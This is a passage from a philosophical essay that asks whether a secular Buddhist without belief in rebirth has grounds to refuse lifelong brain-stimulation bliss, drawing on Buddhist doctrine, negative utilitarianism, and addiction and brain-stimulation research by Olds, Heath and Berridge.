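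Even if the woman doesn't care what her view is called, she needs to know where her reason for refusing the device comes from. If she refuses because she loves her family and her garden, her reason may be excellent, but people who have never heard of the Buddha could give it too. Nor does every goal beyond ending suffering give her a reason to refuse. At six, Lele wanted joy, which is what the engineer is selling. Lele's reply blocks wireheading only if a device can't supply some of the other things worth having, and the woman can explain to someone who doesn't already want them why they matter.

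A similar reply places the positive element in the Buddhist goal itself. A reader of Lele's post quotes Tilmann Vetter's *The Ideas and Meditative Practices of Early Buddhism* (1988). Vetter agrees with Westerhoff that without rebirth "one needs no path to salvation", since suffering ends at death. He adds that a modern person can still follow the Buddha in a significant way by rejecting "the purely negative interpretation of the goal".

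Vetter's suggestion fits the talk with Māgaṇḍiya, in which the Buddha claims to enjoy a delight greater than heaven's. But Lele observes that a very large number of Pali texts are phrased negatively, as instructions to avoid doing things in order to escape suffering. In *Grappling with impermanence* (2020), he describes the traditional view as holding that only the cessation of suffering is truly worth seeking. A secular Buddhist can choose the positive strand without claiming that it was always the whole teaching, and she will then have a reason to go on living and practising. Whether she also has a reason to refuse the device depends on what the positive goal is, because if it is a pleasant state of mind, the engineer can offer to produce it.

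### Would other people suffer?

Another reader told Lele that every suicide adds to the suffering in the world. Lele accepts that a suicide tends to make many other people suffer and probably increases suffering overall. This is a weighty reason against suicide in any real case, and it doesn't depend on rebirth.

Lele doubts that early Buddhists could rely on it, because they thought mainly about ending their own suffering. He mentions two stories in which a hero's quest makes his family suffer. In the tale of Vessantara, a prince gives away even his children, and in Aśvaghoṣa's life of the Buddha, the prince leaves his family behind. Lele takes such stories to suggest that the relatives suffer because they are deluded. In *Buddhism and utilitarianism*, Baker similarly says that early Buddhism recommends compassion mainly because cultivating it is part of one's own path to liberation.

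Modern Buddhists don't have to keep this order of priorities. Flanagan builds his ethics on compassion, and a secular Buddhist who does the same can say that other people's grief counts for as much as her own pain. But their grief is a weaker objection to the device than to suicide, because the user is still alive and her family can visit. They do lose her company and her help, but how serious that is depends on what she owes them, not on her own liberation.

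### Keeping rebirth open

A Buddhist who isn't sure about rebirth can reply to Westerhoff that death may not end suffering. Some agnostics go further and recommend behaving as if rebirth were true. In *Conventionalising rebirth*, Bronwyn Finnigan examines whether they can justify this recommendation, given that they regard rebirth as inconsistent with current science.

She uses the Buddhist distinction between ultimate truth, which concerns what really exists, and conventional truth, which concerns everyday talk. On Mark Siderits's account, only series of physical and mental events exist ultimately, but the claim that there are persons is conventionally true because the idea of a person is useful. Someone who thinks of next year's toothache as *hers* will floss today. Flossing is dull and does nothing for the events that make up the present flosser, but it reduces later pain. So the idea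 of a person leads to a desire that comes true. "The earth is flat" was never conventionally true, even when it was common sense, because anyone who used it to plan a trip to the edge would fail.

Finnigan asks whether rebirth passes this test. Belief in rebirth does extend a person's concern for her own future beyond death, and it gives her possible consequences to consider when she decides what to do. It is harder to show that acting on the belief succeeds. Agnostics usually defend it by pointing out that it makes people kinder and happier now, but someone who acts well to get a good rebirth doesn't achieve that aim by having a happier life now. Finnigan therefore gives "a conditional yes", since the belief counts as conventionally true only if good actions do lead to good rebirths. Agnostics think that they might, because science is unfinished, but can't say that they do.

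This helps an agnostic a little against Westerhoff's argument. It can't help the woman, because she is certain that there is no rebirth. She can't deny rebirth as a fact and then rely on it as a useful fiction. Finnigan notes that even for an agnostic, the chance of rebirth may be too low to carry much weight in a decision.

To object to the device, an agnostic must give some credence to kamma as well as rebirth, and to the idea that clinging to bliss leads to a worse rebirth. Lele points out that Stevenson's cases, even if one accepts them, show no connection between how people behave and how they fare in their next life. Rebirth without kamma would still block Westerhoff's conclusion, because death would be useless as an escape. But it would give no reason to refuse the device, since the user's next life would be as good or bad as if they had refused, and they would have had decades of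 bliss first.

### Final nibbāna and ordinary death

Believing in rebirth doesn't remove every difficulty. Thompson explains that Buddhists distinguish two kinds of nibbāna. Nibbāna "with remainder" is freedom from all mental afflictions in a living person. Nibbāna "without remainder" is the final release from the round of rebirth when such a person dies.

In a comment on Lele's post, Thompson says that this final release is hard to tell apart from death as a materialist understands it. In both cases the aggregates stop, and without a self nothing else is left to continue. The Cārvākas, ancient Indian materialists, thought everyone reaches this state at death, while traditional Buddhists think a person has to end the round of rebirth first. The two sides disagree about how hard the state is to reach, but they may not disagree about what it is.

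According to the discourses, the Buddha held that the question of whether an awakened person exists after death does not apply. Thompson accepts that this answer may help people concentrate on practice, but he doesn't think it helps with the present difficulty. Later Buddhists developed the doctrine of buddha-nature, which offers a solution but brings Buddhism close to Vedānta, a Hindu philosophy, and fits poorly with other Buddhist teachings. Chinese Buddhists arguably played down the story of suffering and rebirth. Thompson concludes that the problem is very old and doesn't arise only for people who want to naturalize Buddhism.

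A traditional Buddhist can reply that final nibbāna is an unconditioned reality, but must still explain how there can be happiness without feeling.

If final nibbāna is the same as what the woman expects death to be, she will reach it whether or not she accepts the device. The only nibbāna she could miss by accepting it is the kind a living person can have, and the engineer will say that craving-free stimulation provides that.

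### Everyone's suffering

Lele reports that Westerhoff extends his argument to Mahāyāna Buddhists, who aim to end the suffering of all beings. Without rebirth, a person who cared only about ending everyone's suffering would have reason to kill, and Lele says that the ideal would be the extinction of all life. Grief isn't a sufficient answer, because extinction would leave nobody to grieve. With rebirth, killing would achieve nothing, because the unenlightened will "simply be reborn", as Baker writes in *Buddhism and effective altruism*.

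Indian philosophers argued about a group called the saṃsāramocakas, "liberators from saṃsāra", who supposedly drew a similar conclusion even though they believed in saṃsāra. They reportedly killed other creatures, mostly insects, for the creatures' own good. Only their opponents mention them. In *The "Liberators from saṃsāra" (saṃsāramocaka)*, Elisa Freschi (2012) thinks that by the time Kumārila and Jayanta wrote about them, they were probably a straw man, useful because everyone condemned them.

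Kumārila used the saṃsāramocakas to show that the wish to help others is not enough to make a religious practice valid, because they had that wish. He wanted an authority beyond reason. An essay in Dhaky and Shah's *Jambu Jyoti* says that he may have been the first to mention them, and that Bhavya later used them to argue that scripture without reason is not enough. Otherwise the saṃsāramocakas would be justified too, since their scriptures prescribe killing. Neither philosopher seriously considered that the group might be right.

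R. N. Smart made the modern version of the objection in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Negative utilitarians hold that we should minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness. Smart imagines a ruler who can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Letting people live out their natural lives would involve some suffering, so a negative utilitarian would have to say that the ruler has a duty to kill them. Smart calls this wicked. He thinks ordinary utilitarians can explain why, because they also count the enjoyment the victims would have had.

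Smart took the principle from remarks by Karl Popper, but he admitted that Popper also had principles against tyranny and intolerance, which might restrain the ruler. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, later wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian of this kind.

Knutsson (2017) traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who in 1955 raised it against his own view that some evils are too bad for any good to counterbalance. Knutsson denies that it is a reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism. If someone could kill everybody and replace them with slightly happier beings, an ordinary utilitarian would have to approve, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering. Knutsson finds it less objectionable to kill to prevent something worse than to kill to create more happiness. His argument suggests that the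 problem is partly in letting a total of well-being, however calculated, decide whether to kill, though this doesn't make the ruler's act acceptable.

Baker writes in *Buddhism and utilitarianism* that Buddhist ethics begins with the problem of dukkha and sets out paths to solving it, and doesn't require us to maximise a total. Davis notes that Buddhist traditions generally agree on a precept against killing. If a secular Buddhist treats this precept as a limit on how anyone may end suffering, she can condemn the ruler without believing in rebirth. She would still have to justify the limit, but so would most people, since they accept some such limit too. The engineer can also accept the limit, because the device doesn't kill anyone.

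Smart's remedy of counting enjoyment as well as suffering helps the engineer even more. If the only aim is to minimise felt pain, an empty world and a world where everyone is on permanent stimulation are equally good. Once enjoyment counts, the second world is better than both the empty world and ours. Anyone who wants to reject both worlds, including someone writing an objective for an AI system, has to value something other than pleasure and the absence of pain, or limit what one may do to people for the sake of either.

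## Can pleasure that never stops still count as suffering?

Someone who only wants to avoid pain has no reason to refuse permanent stimulation, unless the bliss itself hurts in some way. Two of the premises that don't depend on rebirth or the unconditioned suggest that it might: people who crave a pleasure suffer when it ends, and pleasure strengthens craving without satisfying it. A secular Buddhist can check both against brain research.

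### A hypothesis about one life

On the traditional account, contact with an object leads to feeling, feeling to craving, craving to clinging, and clinging to another birth. A secular Buddhist has to replace the last step with distress in this life. She hypothesizes that the more people indulge in a pleasure, the more they crave it, and that this craving distresses them.

People might be distressed because they can't get a pleasure, because it has stopped, or even while they are enjoying it. Only distress during the pleasure would count against permanent stimulation, because the user has the pleasure continuously until death.

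Several findings would count against the hypothesis. People might indulge in a pleasure for years without wanting it more. They might crave something intensely, always have it, and show no distress in what they say, what they do or how their bodies react. Or they might be as upset at losing pleasures they never craved as at losing ones they did, so craving would not explain the distress.

### When the pleasure stops

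The first premise resembles a psychological theory, the opponent-process theory of addiction. As *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) summarises it, a drug first sets off a pleasant process, then an unpleasant one that restores the balance. With repeated use, the unpleasant process grows stronger and lasts longer while the pleasant one stays the same, so the user gets less pleasure from the drug and feels worse afterwards.

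Robinson and Berridge agree that many addicted people take drugs to escape this distress, but they doubt that it is the main problem in addiction. They cite a study of cocaine users whose withdrawal symptoms seemed mild and brief, and another that found some people with alcohol use disorder still enjoy drinking and have no significant withdrawal symptoms. People also relapse months or years after withdrawal is over.

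So the end of a pleasure often hurts, but how much depends on the pleasure and the person. Withdrawal is also imperfect evidence of craving, since a body that has adapted to a drug may react badly to its absence whether or not the person craves it. Still, the end of a pleasure hurts often enough to be a good reason to avoid ordinary stimulation, which wears off many times. That reason doesn't apply to permanent stimulation, except that a user might fear in advance that it will end.

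### Rats that pressed all day

The evidence on whether pleasure feeds craving starts with Olds and Milner's (1954) *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, in which rats could press a lever that sent a current into their own brains. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour, and that Olds and Milner counted the 30-second intervals that contained at least one press. If a rat pressed more while the lever worked, they concluded that the current was rewarding. The effect was so strong in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, that they thought it might exceed that of any reward previously used with animals.

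Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that a rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour, and at some brain sites to 5,000 or 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To measure how much rats wanted the current, Olds made them cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

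Olds considered whether the rats might be pressing the pedal out of mere compulsion in a small box, so he had some of them run through a maze to reach it. Their first run of the day averaged more than 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They had not yet been stimulated that day, so they must have remembered what was at the other end.

The results from these rats only partly support the Buddhist hypothesis. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus did not seem to get enough until they were exhausted, but rats with electrodes further forward seemed to get enough sooner. One of these pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it could continue all day. Olds also did not find that the wanting kept growing, since his rats generally pressed at the same rate for months. In some experiments,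 it does grow. *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus* reports that rats sought laser stimulation of their neurons more after long experience of it.

### People with a switch

People can describe what the stimulation feels like, but few have received it, and some of the best-known reports come from unethical research. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began publishing human cases in the early 1960s. In a 1963 experiment, his group implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button. The researchers labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive" and kept changing which ones the man could activate. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* cites the experiment as a clear example of mind control.

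A later study was worse. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reports that Heath implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old gay man, known as B-19, who had been hospitalized repeatedly for chronic suicidal depression. Heath then tested whether pleasurable stimulation would get the man to have sex with a female prostitute. Mind Hacks describes B-19 as consenting, but a suicidal patient who depends on his doctor is not well placed to refuse. That dependence also gives him reasons to say what the doctor hopes to hear, which makes such reports less reliable.

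One of Heath's findings is nevertheless important. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients who could stimulate their own brains, and concludes that patients will stimulate some regions at a high frequency "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". Frequent self-stimulation is therefore not enough to show that a patient is enjoying it.

The most detailed case comes from ordinary medicine. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, though no orgasm. These were strongest when she left the current on at 75 per cent of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength.

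According to the report quoted by Mind Hacks, at her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current, even though stimulation had brought on several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive.

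Her story follows the hypothesis closely. She had a pleasant feeling, came to crave it, pursued it despite great harm to herself and ended up anxious. She also wished she wanted it less. But permanent stimulation is supposed to give people as much pleasure as they want, and she kept trying to turn the current up, which suggests that she never had that much.

Portenoy and colleagues conclude that the case "establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation", and a single case is enough for that. It can't show how many people with the same electrode would become addicted, or that craving caused the woman's anxiety. She was already ill, and the stimulation had widespread effects on her brain and weakened the left side of her body while it was on. Doctors are also more likely to write about a patient with an ulcerated finger than about one who enjoys the sensation and lives normally.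 Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of a "morphine like" sensation that he got by switching his device on and off, but reports no comparable harm.

### Wanting without liking

All this evidence has the same weakness. Pressing a button shows that a rat or a person wants the stimulation, but they may want it without enjoying it. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades distinguishing wanting from enjoyment.

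Berridge (2018) recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and most of his colleagues used to believe that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, caused pleasure. To test this, they measured liking by facial reactions, since babies and rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. They expected rats without dopamine to like sugar less. But rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant areas reacted to sweetness as usual, although they never ate or drank voluntarily. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, rats wanted to eat more but showed no more liking for the food.

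Later studies of people had similar results. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want food or cocaine, but not how much they say they like it. Berridge also points to patients with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. In 15 per cent or more, the drugs cause compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or other pursuits, and these patients don't seem to enjoy such activities any more than before.

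Wanting in Berridge's sense is a pull towards a reward or something that signals one, and it need not be conscious. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either and said both were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often.

This casts doubt on the usual picture of rats in ecstasy. Berridge thinks the famous electrodes may not have caused much pleasure, though they certainly caused wanting. *Wanting what hurts* reports that stimulating certain neurons in the amygdala is enough to attract rats to something that harms them. The woman with the thalamic electrode did report erotic sensations, so stimulation is sometimes pleasant. But we can infer little about how pleasant it was from the strength of her compulsion.

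Reports of elevated mood are similarly hard to interpret. Berridge quotes two cases in which doctors switched on an electrode for the first time. One woman talked so much that nobody could interrupt her, and her neurologists reported that she "was in love with two neurologists" and tried to embrace and kiss people. A man in Cologne remarked that he had never visited the city's cathedral, and went to see it the next day. Berridge thinks that both patients had a sudden surge of wanting, which then became directed at something particular. The woman sounds elated, but the reports mainly describe what the two patients did, so they are weak evidence about how good either felt.

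### What feeds craving?

Robinson and Berridge explain addiction as incentive sensitization. When vulnerable people take a drug repeatedly, their dopamine systems become more reactive to it and to reminders of it. They want the drug more, while their liking for it may stay the same or even decline. This heightened reactivity can last for years after they stop taking the drug. A later review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, restates these claims and considers whether they also hold for opioids.

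This fits the Buddha's comparison with a leper who keeps searing his sores. People can want something more and more while it satisfies them less and less. But the theory also corrects the Buddhist account by attributing the growth in wanting to changes in the dopamine system rather than to the pleasure. A person could therefore, in principle, have a great deal of pleasure without much growth in craving.

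Not everyone who takes addictive drugs becomes addicted. Robinson and Berridge say that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin do, and that fewer than 4 per cent of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. These findings are evidence against the claim that indulgence always makes craving grow until it takes over a person's life. They don't refute the Buddha's weaker claim about everyone who indulges in sensual pleasures without giving up craving, because people can crave something without being addicted to it.

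The pattern of use also matters. Rats that can take cocaine only in bursts, with pauses in between, become more sensitized and behave more like addicts than rats with continuous access for six or more hours a day. If brain stimulation works the same way, ordinary stimulation, which has gaps between sessions, may feed craving more than permanent stimulation would.

A secular Buddhist therefore has a solid case against ordinary stimulation. The stimulation risks creating a craving that outgrows the pleasure, and it repeatedly leaves the user without what she craves. Not every user would be badly affected, but nobody could be sure in advance that she would be spared. A hedonist can accept this case too, since it depends only on how the user is likely to feel over her life.

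### A craving that is always met

Permanent stimulation is harder to judge because the user always has what she craves. The experiments on wanting are less helpful here because they mostly concern rewards that an animal or a person has yet to get, not the continuation of a pleasure they already have. Wanting in Berridge's sense also comes in bursts. When researchers kept rats' dopamine high for an hour, the rats' wanting still peaked when a signal for the reward appeared, and faded within a minute or so after the signal went away. A user might likewise crave her bliss mainly when something reminded her that she could lose it.

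Harris argues that craving is frustrated even during a pleasure, because it seeks something lasting among passing events. His argument applies to this kind of craving too. He cites a discourse that compares a person who craves to a starving dog that gnaws a bone smeared with blood and keeps tasting it, but is never fed because the bone has no meat.

But the user may not crave anything lasting. If she craves another moment of bliss and gets one, her craving is satisfied. Harris could answer that craving, as Buddhists understand it, always involves the mistaken belief that its object will last. Even so, a mistaken belief doesn't have to be unpleasant. A child who believes that the summer holidays will never end may still enjoy them. To call the user's state suffering, a Buddhist has to show that the mistake makes her feel worse.

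Perhaps the craving makes the user feel worse without her noticing. People do have emotional reactions that they can't report. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to be aware of them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it. Those who saw angry faces poured and drank less, and were willing to pay less. Neither group reported any change in mood. So the user's statement that she feels wonderful doesn't rule out a hidden dissatisfaction. But the hidden reactions in this experiment affected what people did, so a Buddhist who believes in a hidden dissatisfaction should be able to point to similar signs. These might include restlessness, or a preference for the same pleasure without the craving among people who have tried both. Nobody has such evidence about permanent stimulation.

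Some evidence suggests that wanting is not always unpleasant. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought of hunger, thirst and sexual desire as unpleasant "drives", and of reward as relief from them. On this theory, a craving that is always met would be like an itch that somebody is always scratching. Olds thought his results counted heavily against the theory, and experiments in the 1960s weakened it further. Researchers found that rats would work to switch on an electrode that could make them eat, drink or mate. If the urges had been unpleasant, the rats should have avoided the electrode.

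More recent results are mixed. In one experiment, mice avoided a flavour they had tasted while researchers stimulated their hunger neurons, as if the hunger had been unpleasant. In another, mice worked to switch the same neurons on. In a study of thirst, mice worked to switch the stimulation off. Berridge suspects that unnaturally strong stimulation may explain some of the unpleasantness, but he grants that intense hunger and thirst can be unpleasant. Wanting therefore seems to be unpleasant only in some conditions, which is not enough to support the Buddhist argument.

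Some philosophers would say that permanent stimulation is good for its user. They think that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, and the user has a very strong desire that is satisfied all the time. As Harris notes, defenders of this theory often count only the desires that a rational and well-informed person would have, since people want many things that are bad for them. With this restriction, the stimulation counts as good for the user only if such a person would want to have a craving this strong.

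There are two better reasons to think she wouldn't. The first is that craving makes her vulnerable. As long as the device works, she is like someone with a severe nut allergy who never comes across a nut. The allergy isn't hurting her, but she would be better off without it. If she knows the device might fail, she may fear losing her bliss, and that fear would be real distress within this life. Making the device more reliable would reduce the fear only if she trusted it.

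The second reason is that her craving may conflict with other things she wants. The woman with the thalamic electrode begged for limits on her access to it. Robinson and Berridge describe addicted people who have intense urges to take a drug despite a sincere desire to quit. Someone on permanent stimulation could be in the same position. She might wish to spend an afternoon with her daughter but be frustrated because she couldn't bring herself to leave the device, even though she always had the stimulation she craved.

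The best conclusion is that a craving that is always met is not suffering merely because it is a craving. It is bad for the user if she fears losing the pleasure, or if it keeps her from doing what she would otherwise choose. Both seem likely for a real person, so a secular Buddhist has a good reason to be wary of permanent stimulation. But that reason would not apply to a user who trusted the device completely and wanted nothing that conflicted with the bliss. A Buddhist could then show only that she had a weakness that would never harm her, which would hardly outweigh a lifetime of intense pleasure. The objection would be much stronger with evidence that craving is distressing even when satisfied, and that the distress goes away when the craving does.

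### Can a device remove the craving?

The engineer's best response is to offer stimulation without craving. If permanent stimulation is bad because the user fears losing her bliss or can't give it up, removing craving and aversion solves the problem.

Laboratory evidence suggests that pleasure can occur without craving. This weakens a reply a Buddhist might make, that no device can separate the two because pleasure always brings craving with it. The rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still liked sweet tastes, and Robinson and Berridge report that a drug which worked on other brain chemicals could make them like a taste more. In normal rats, researchers have found "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre, where the right chemical can double or triple the signs of liking. Dopamine doesn't have this effect there.

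This is still far from lifelong bliss. The hotspots have to work together. If researchers suppress one while stimulating another, the extra liking disappears, though wanting may still increase. Rats licking their lips at sugar for a few seconds are also weak evidence about what a person could enjoy for decades. Removing wanting could also be dangerous, since the rats without dopamine would not even feed themselves. The engineer would have to remove craving but leave the user enough motivation to eat or visit her daughter. Nobody has shown how to do this, but it may be possible, because Berridge distinguishes the dopamine-driven pull from more deliberate desires, which rely on memories and expectations and depend less on dopamine.

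A Buddhist has a further reason not to say that pleasure and craving are inseparable: her own tradition denies it. Harris's awakened person enjoys an apple, and no craving follows. If that were impossible, the Buddhist would have to give up the premise that a person can live without craving and be better off. She can still claim that only wisdom separates pleasure from craving, because craving comes from ignorance, which no electrode can cure. But if a device did remove the craving, she could object only that the user lacked wisdom, and she would need to explain why that is bad for someone who is in bliss and craves nothing.

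## What can replace nibbāna as something better than engineered bliss?

A traditional Buddhist can say that someone who is in bliss and free of craving is still missing something better. Nibbāna has no causes, so nothing can take it away, and any pleasure that a machine or a heaven produces looks second-rate beside it. This argument works even if the bliss feels perfect. A Buddhist who doesn't believe in an unconditioned nibbāna has to name some other goal that is better than the bliss, and defining that goal so that no device can reach it isn't enough.

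### When everything is conditioned

Thompson counts the unconditioned as part of the "driving engine" of Buddhist thought, a small set of propositions that he states in two forms. In the first, everything that depends on conditions is impermanent, unsatisfactory and without a self, while nibbāna is "unconditioned peace". The second is the four seals, which Tibetan Buddhists treat as the minimum a view must contain to count as Buddhist. Here everything conditioned is still impermanent, but only things contaminated by ignorance, attachment or anger are suffering. Thompson accepts neither form, which is his main reason for not being a Buddhist.

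The first form is of little use to a secular Buddhist, because friendship, wisdom and a meditator's peace are as conditioned as bliss from an electrode. All of them will end, so their impermanence is no reason to prefer one to another.

The woman might answer that an ideal can be useful even if nothing meets it. No court is perfectly just, but people still criticise courts for falling short of perfect justice. Someone could similarly treat a peace that never ends as a standard while doubting that anyone attains it. But she would still have to compare her actual options by how close each comes to the ideal, and craving-free stimulation comes fairly close.

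She could also say that some conditioned states are more fragile than others. Bliss that depends on one battery is easier to lose than calm that depends on decades of habit. The worry is reasonable, but an engineer can add a second battery, and a stroke can undo a meditator's habits. The objection then depends on which is more reliable, and that might be the device.

The four seals suggest that a Buddhist can better test for conditioned suffering by asking whether ignorance, attachment or anger contaminates a state than by asking whether the state has causes. Permanent stimulation fails this test because the user is attached to her bliss. An awakened person's enjoyment of an apple passes the test, even though it soon ends. The test is close to Harris's account of conditioned suffering, and a naturalist can use it, since it requires only that the contamination can end.

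Craving-free stimulation removes attachment and anger, so whether the user's bliss is contaminated depends on whether ignorance remains. The device, as defined, doesn't stop her from knowing that her bliss is a passing process in a nervous system, and she could also study Buddhist philosophy. Goodman (2014), in *Buddhism, Naturalism, and the Pursuit of Happiness*, would say that such study is not enough, because people who profess no-self still relate to their lives from an instinctive sense of self. Nobody knows whether that sense would survive the removal of craving and aversion. If it did, a Buddhist could call her bliss contaminated, though it would remain unclear why that is bad for her.

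### Freedom from reactivity

Batchelor's replacement is the most modest, since he counts moments of not reacting as a taste of nibbāna. These moments have causes and soon pass.

If these moments are good simply because reactivity is absent, craving-free stimulation is better than any mindfulness course. Jane, Batchelor's student with the burn scars, still had her pain and some of her distress about it, while someone receiving the stimulation would have neither.

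But Batchelor describes a freedom *not to react*, which sounds more like an ability than an absence. A recovering alcoholic who can sit in a bar and order water has an ability that a man stranded on an island without alcohol may lack, although both are sober. The user of the device is like the man on the island. If the device might fail, she has a good reason to prefer Jane's kind of freedom, but that reason weakens as the device becomes more reliable.

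Batchelor can also appeal to the last of his four tasks, the eightfold path. It trains conduct as well as attention, so letting go of craving matters partly because of how people can live afterwards. Craving-free stimulation would accomplish the second and third tasks, but the user would still have to understand dukkha and cultivate the path. If she did both, it is hard to see what Batchelor could object to. If she did nothing with her freedom, he could object to that, but that is different from objecting that the freedom was fake.

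### A life of wisdom, virtue and mindfulness

Flanagan's replacement for nibbāna is a way of life. In the formula quoted in Anthony Campbell's review of *The Bodhisattva's Brain*, flourishing involves "an active life of wisdom, virtue, and mindfulness", and such a life "reliably, but not necessarily" yields happiness of a Buddhist kind. Wisdom means recognising that everything is impermanent, oneself included. Virtue means keeping moral precepts and cultivating compassion and lovingkindness. Mindfulness doesn't require formal meditation and can be part of how a person lives.

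The formula allows a person to flourish without being happy, as a wise and kind woman might if she suffered from depression all her life. It is less obvious whether someone can be happy in Flanagan's sense without wisdom and virtue. Goodman quotes the claim that Flanagan considers most plausible for Buddhists, which is that virtue, together with wisdom and mindfulness, "is the normal and reliable cause of happiness". A normal cause need not be the only one, so this claim doesn't require happiness to come from wisdom and virtue, although flourishing does require both.

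Flanagan also holds what he calls the "normative exclusion thesis". In Goodman's summary, good feelings don't count if people get them in a morally unacceptable way. That excludes a successful swindler's contentment, but it doesn't clearly exclude the contentment of a woman who buys a wireheading device with her own money and neglects nobody, unless we assume that wireheading is morally unacceptable, which is what she is trying to find out.

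Flanagan's reply to three critics, *Buddhism and the Scientific Image* (2014), does not discuss pills or similar shortcuts. However, *Whose happiness which flourishing* (2013), a blog post that seems to quote his book, says that naturalized Buddhism offers "no false promises, no positive illusions, no delusions". A Buddhist could use this line against a pill that made people happy by making them believe they were loved or would live for ever. That objection does not rule out craving-free stimulation, which doesn't have to make anyone believe anything false.

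Flanagan's view of meditation makes it even harder to distinguish practice from shortcuts. In his reply, he compares two explanations of why meditation might make people less selfish. Goodman and most Buddhists think that meditators see through the illusion of a self. Flanagan favours the explanation that meditation alters consciousness so that people feel less like a self and loosen their attachments, whether or not the self is an illusion. He adds that if meditation did this by inducing a false view, it would be bad by Buddhist standards. But if he is right about how meditation works, a meditator can't assume that her peace comes from insight while the peace of someone using engineered bliss comes only from a change in the brain.

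Flanagan does have a reason to refuse some uses of the device, since he thinks flourishing lies partly outside the head. He writes that even a naturalized Buddhism doesn't rank "narrow hedonic goods like happiness" above meaning, purpose and relations with others. He could therefore object to using an electrode to make a lonely woman feel befriended, because she would still have no friend.

This is an objection to a life of nothing but bliss, not to bliss itself. The definition of craving-free stimulation doesn't limit what the user does, so she might teach, raise a child and sit with the dying while the current is on. Flanagan would have to count such a life as flourishing if it were wise, virtuous and mindful. His objection therefore depends on the empirical question of whether people in lifelong bliss would have enough motivation to do these things.

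A hedonist will also ask why aims and friends matter, apart from how they feel. Flanagan's *Buddhist persons eudaimoniabuddha* starts from Aristotle's view that everyone seeks to flourish but people disagree about what flourishing is. Flanagan adds labels to the word to keep the Buddhist, Aristotelian and hedonist conceptions apart, but offers no opinion on whether any shared logic could decide between them. So if the woman says that the device can't give her Buddhist flourishing, the engineer can reply that it gives her hedonist flourishing. She has explained which kind she wants but hasn't shown that it is better.

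Evidence that Buddhist practice works wouldn't settle whether its goal is better than engineered bliss. Thompson grants that people who cultivate their intentions according to some conception of well-being are more likely to achieve that kind of well-being, but he denies that science can show that the conception is the right one.

### Is virtue a means or a part?

Flanagan takes the goal of Buddhist practice to be a tranquil state of mind that comes from a sense of living a worthwhile life, "caused or constituted" by wisdom, virtue and mindfulness. In *Examining the Bodhisattva's Brain*, Finnigan (2014) thinks Flanagan needs to choose between "caused" and "constituted". If virtue only causes a good state, its value may lie entirely in what it produces. Someone who wants tranquillity should then be happy to swap virtue for an electrode, just as someone who wants nails in a wall should be happy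 to swap a hammer for a nail gun. If virtue is part of the good life, nothing else can replace it.

The second option excludes the device, but Finnigan argues that it is hard to combine with no-self. The Abhidharma, a body of early Buddhist philosophy, analyses persons into simple momentary events. It treats causal power as a mark of what is real, and wholes as mental constructions. A good life made up of virtues is a whole, so a Buddhist who accepts this analysis can easily say that virtue causes happiness, but will struggle to say that virtue is part of a flourishing life.

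Finnigan considers two possible solutions. A Buddhist could treat virtues as having purposes, much as biologists say a heart has a function, and argue that a purpose is a kind of cause. Or the Buddhist could follow the Madhyamaka school, whose philosophers accept persons and their qualities as conventionally real. But some of these philosophers accept conventional truths, such as that fire causes smoke, because ordinary people already agree about them. Ordinary people, including the engineer and the woman, don't agree about how to live.

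Flanagan replies that he never accepted the reductive view of persons. His own view is closer to Aristotle's, in that people are real but have no souls. He also says he uses "cause" as scientists do, to mean that changing one thing would change another. His reply deals with the conflict over no-self, but it doesn't protect virtue from replacement, because an electrode is also a cause in this sense.

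Finnigan also disputes Flanagan's claim that nearly all Buddhists share his conception of the goal. She says they do share the four noble truths and the eightfold path, but the earliest records describe the goal mostly in negative terms, so its positive content is an open question. Goodman, for instance, reads Buddhist ethics as a form of consequentialism. Flanagan answers that classical Buddhism has a conception of a flourishing life "inside itself", which naturalists can extract, and that he doesn't claim flourishing is the source of all value in Buddhism. He regards his account as compatible with Goodman's.

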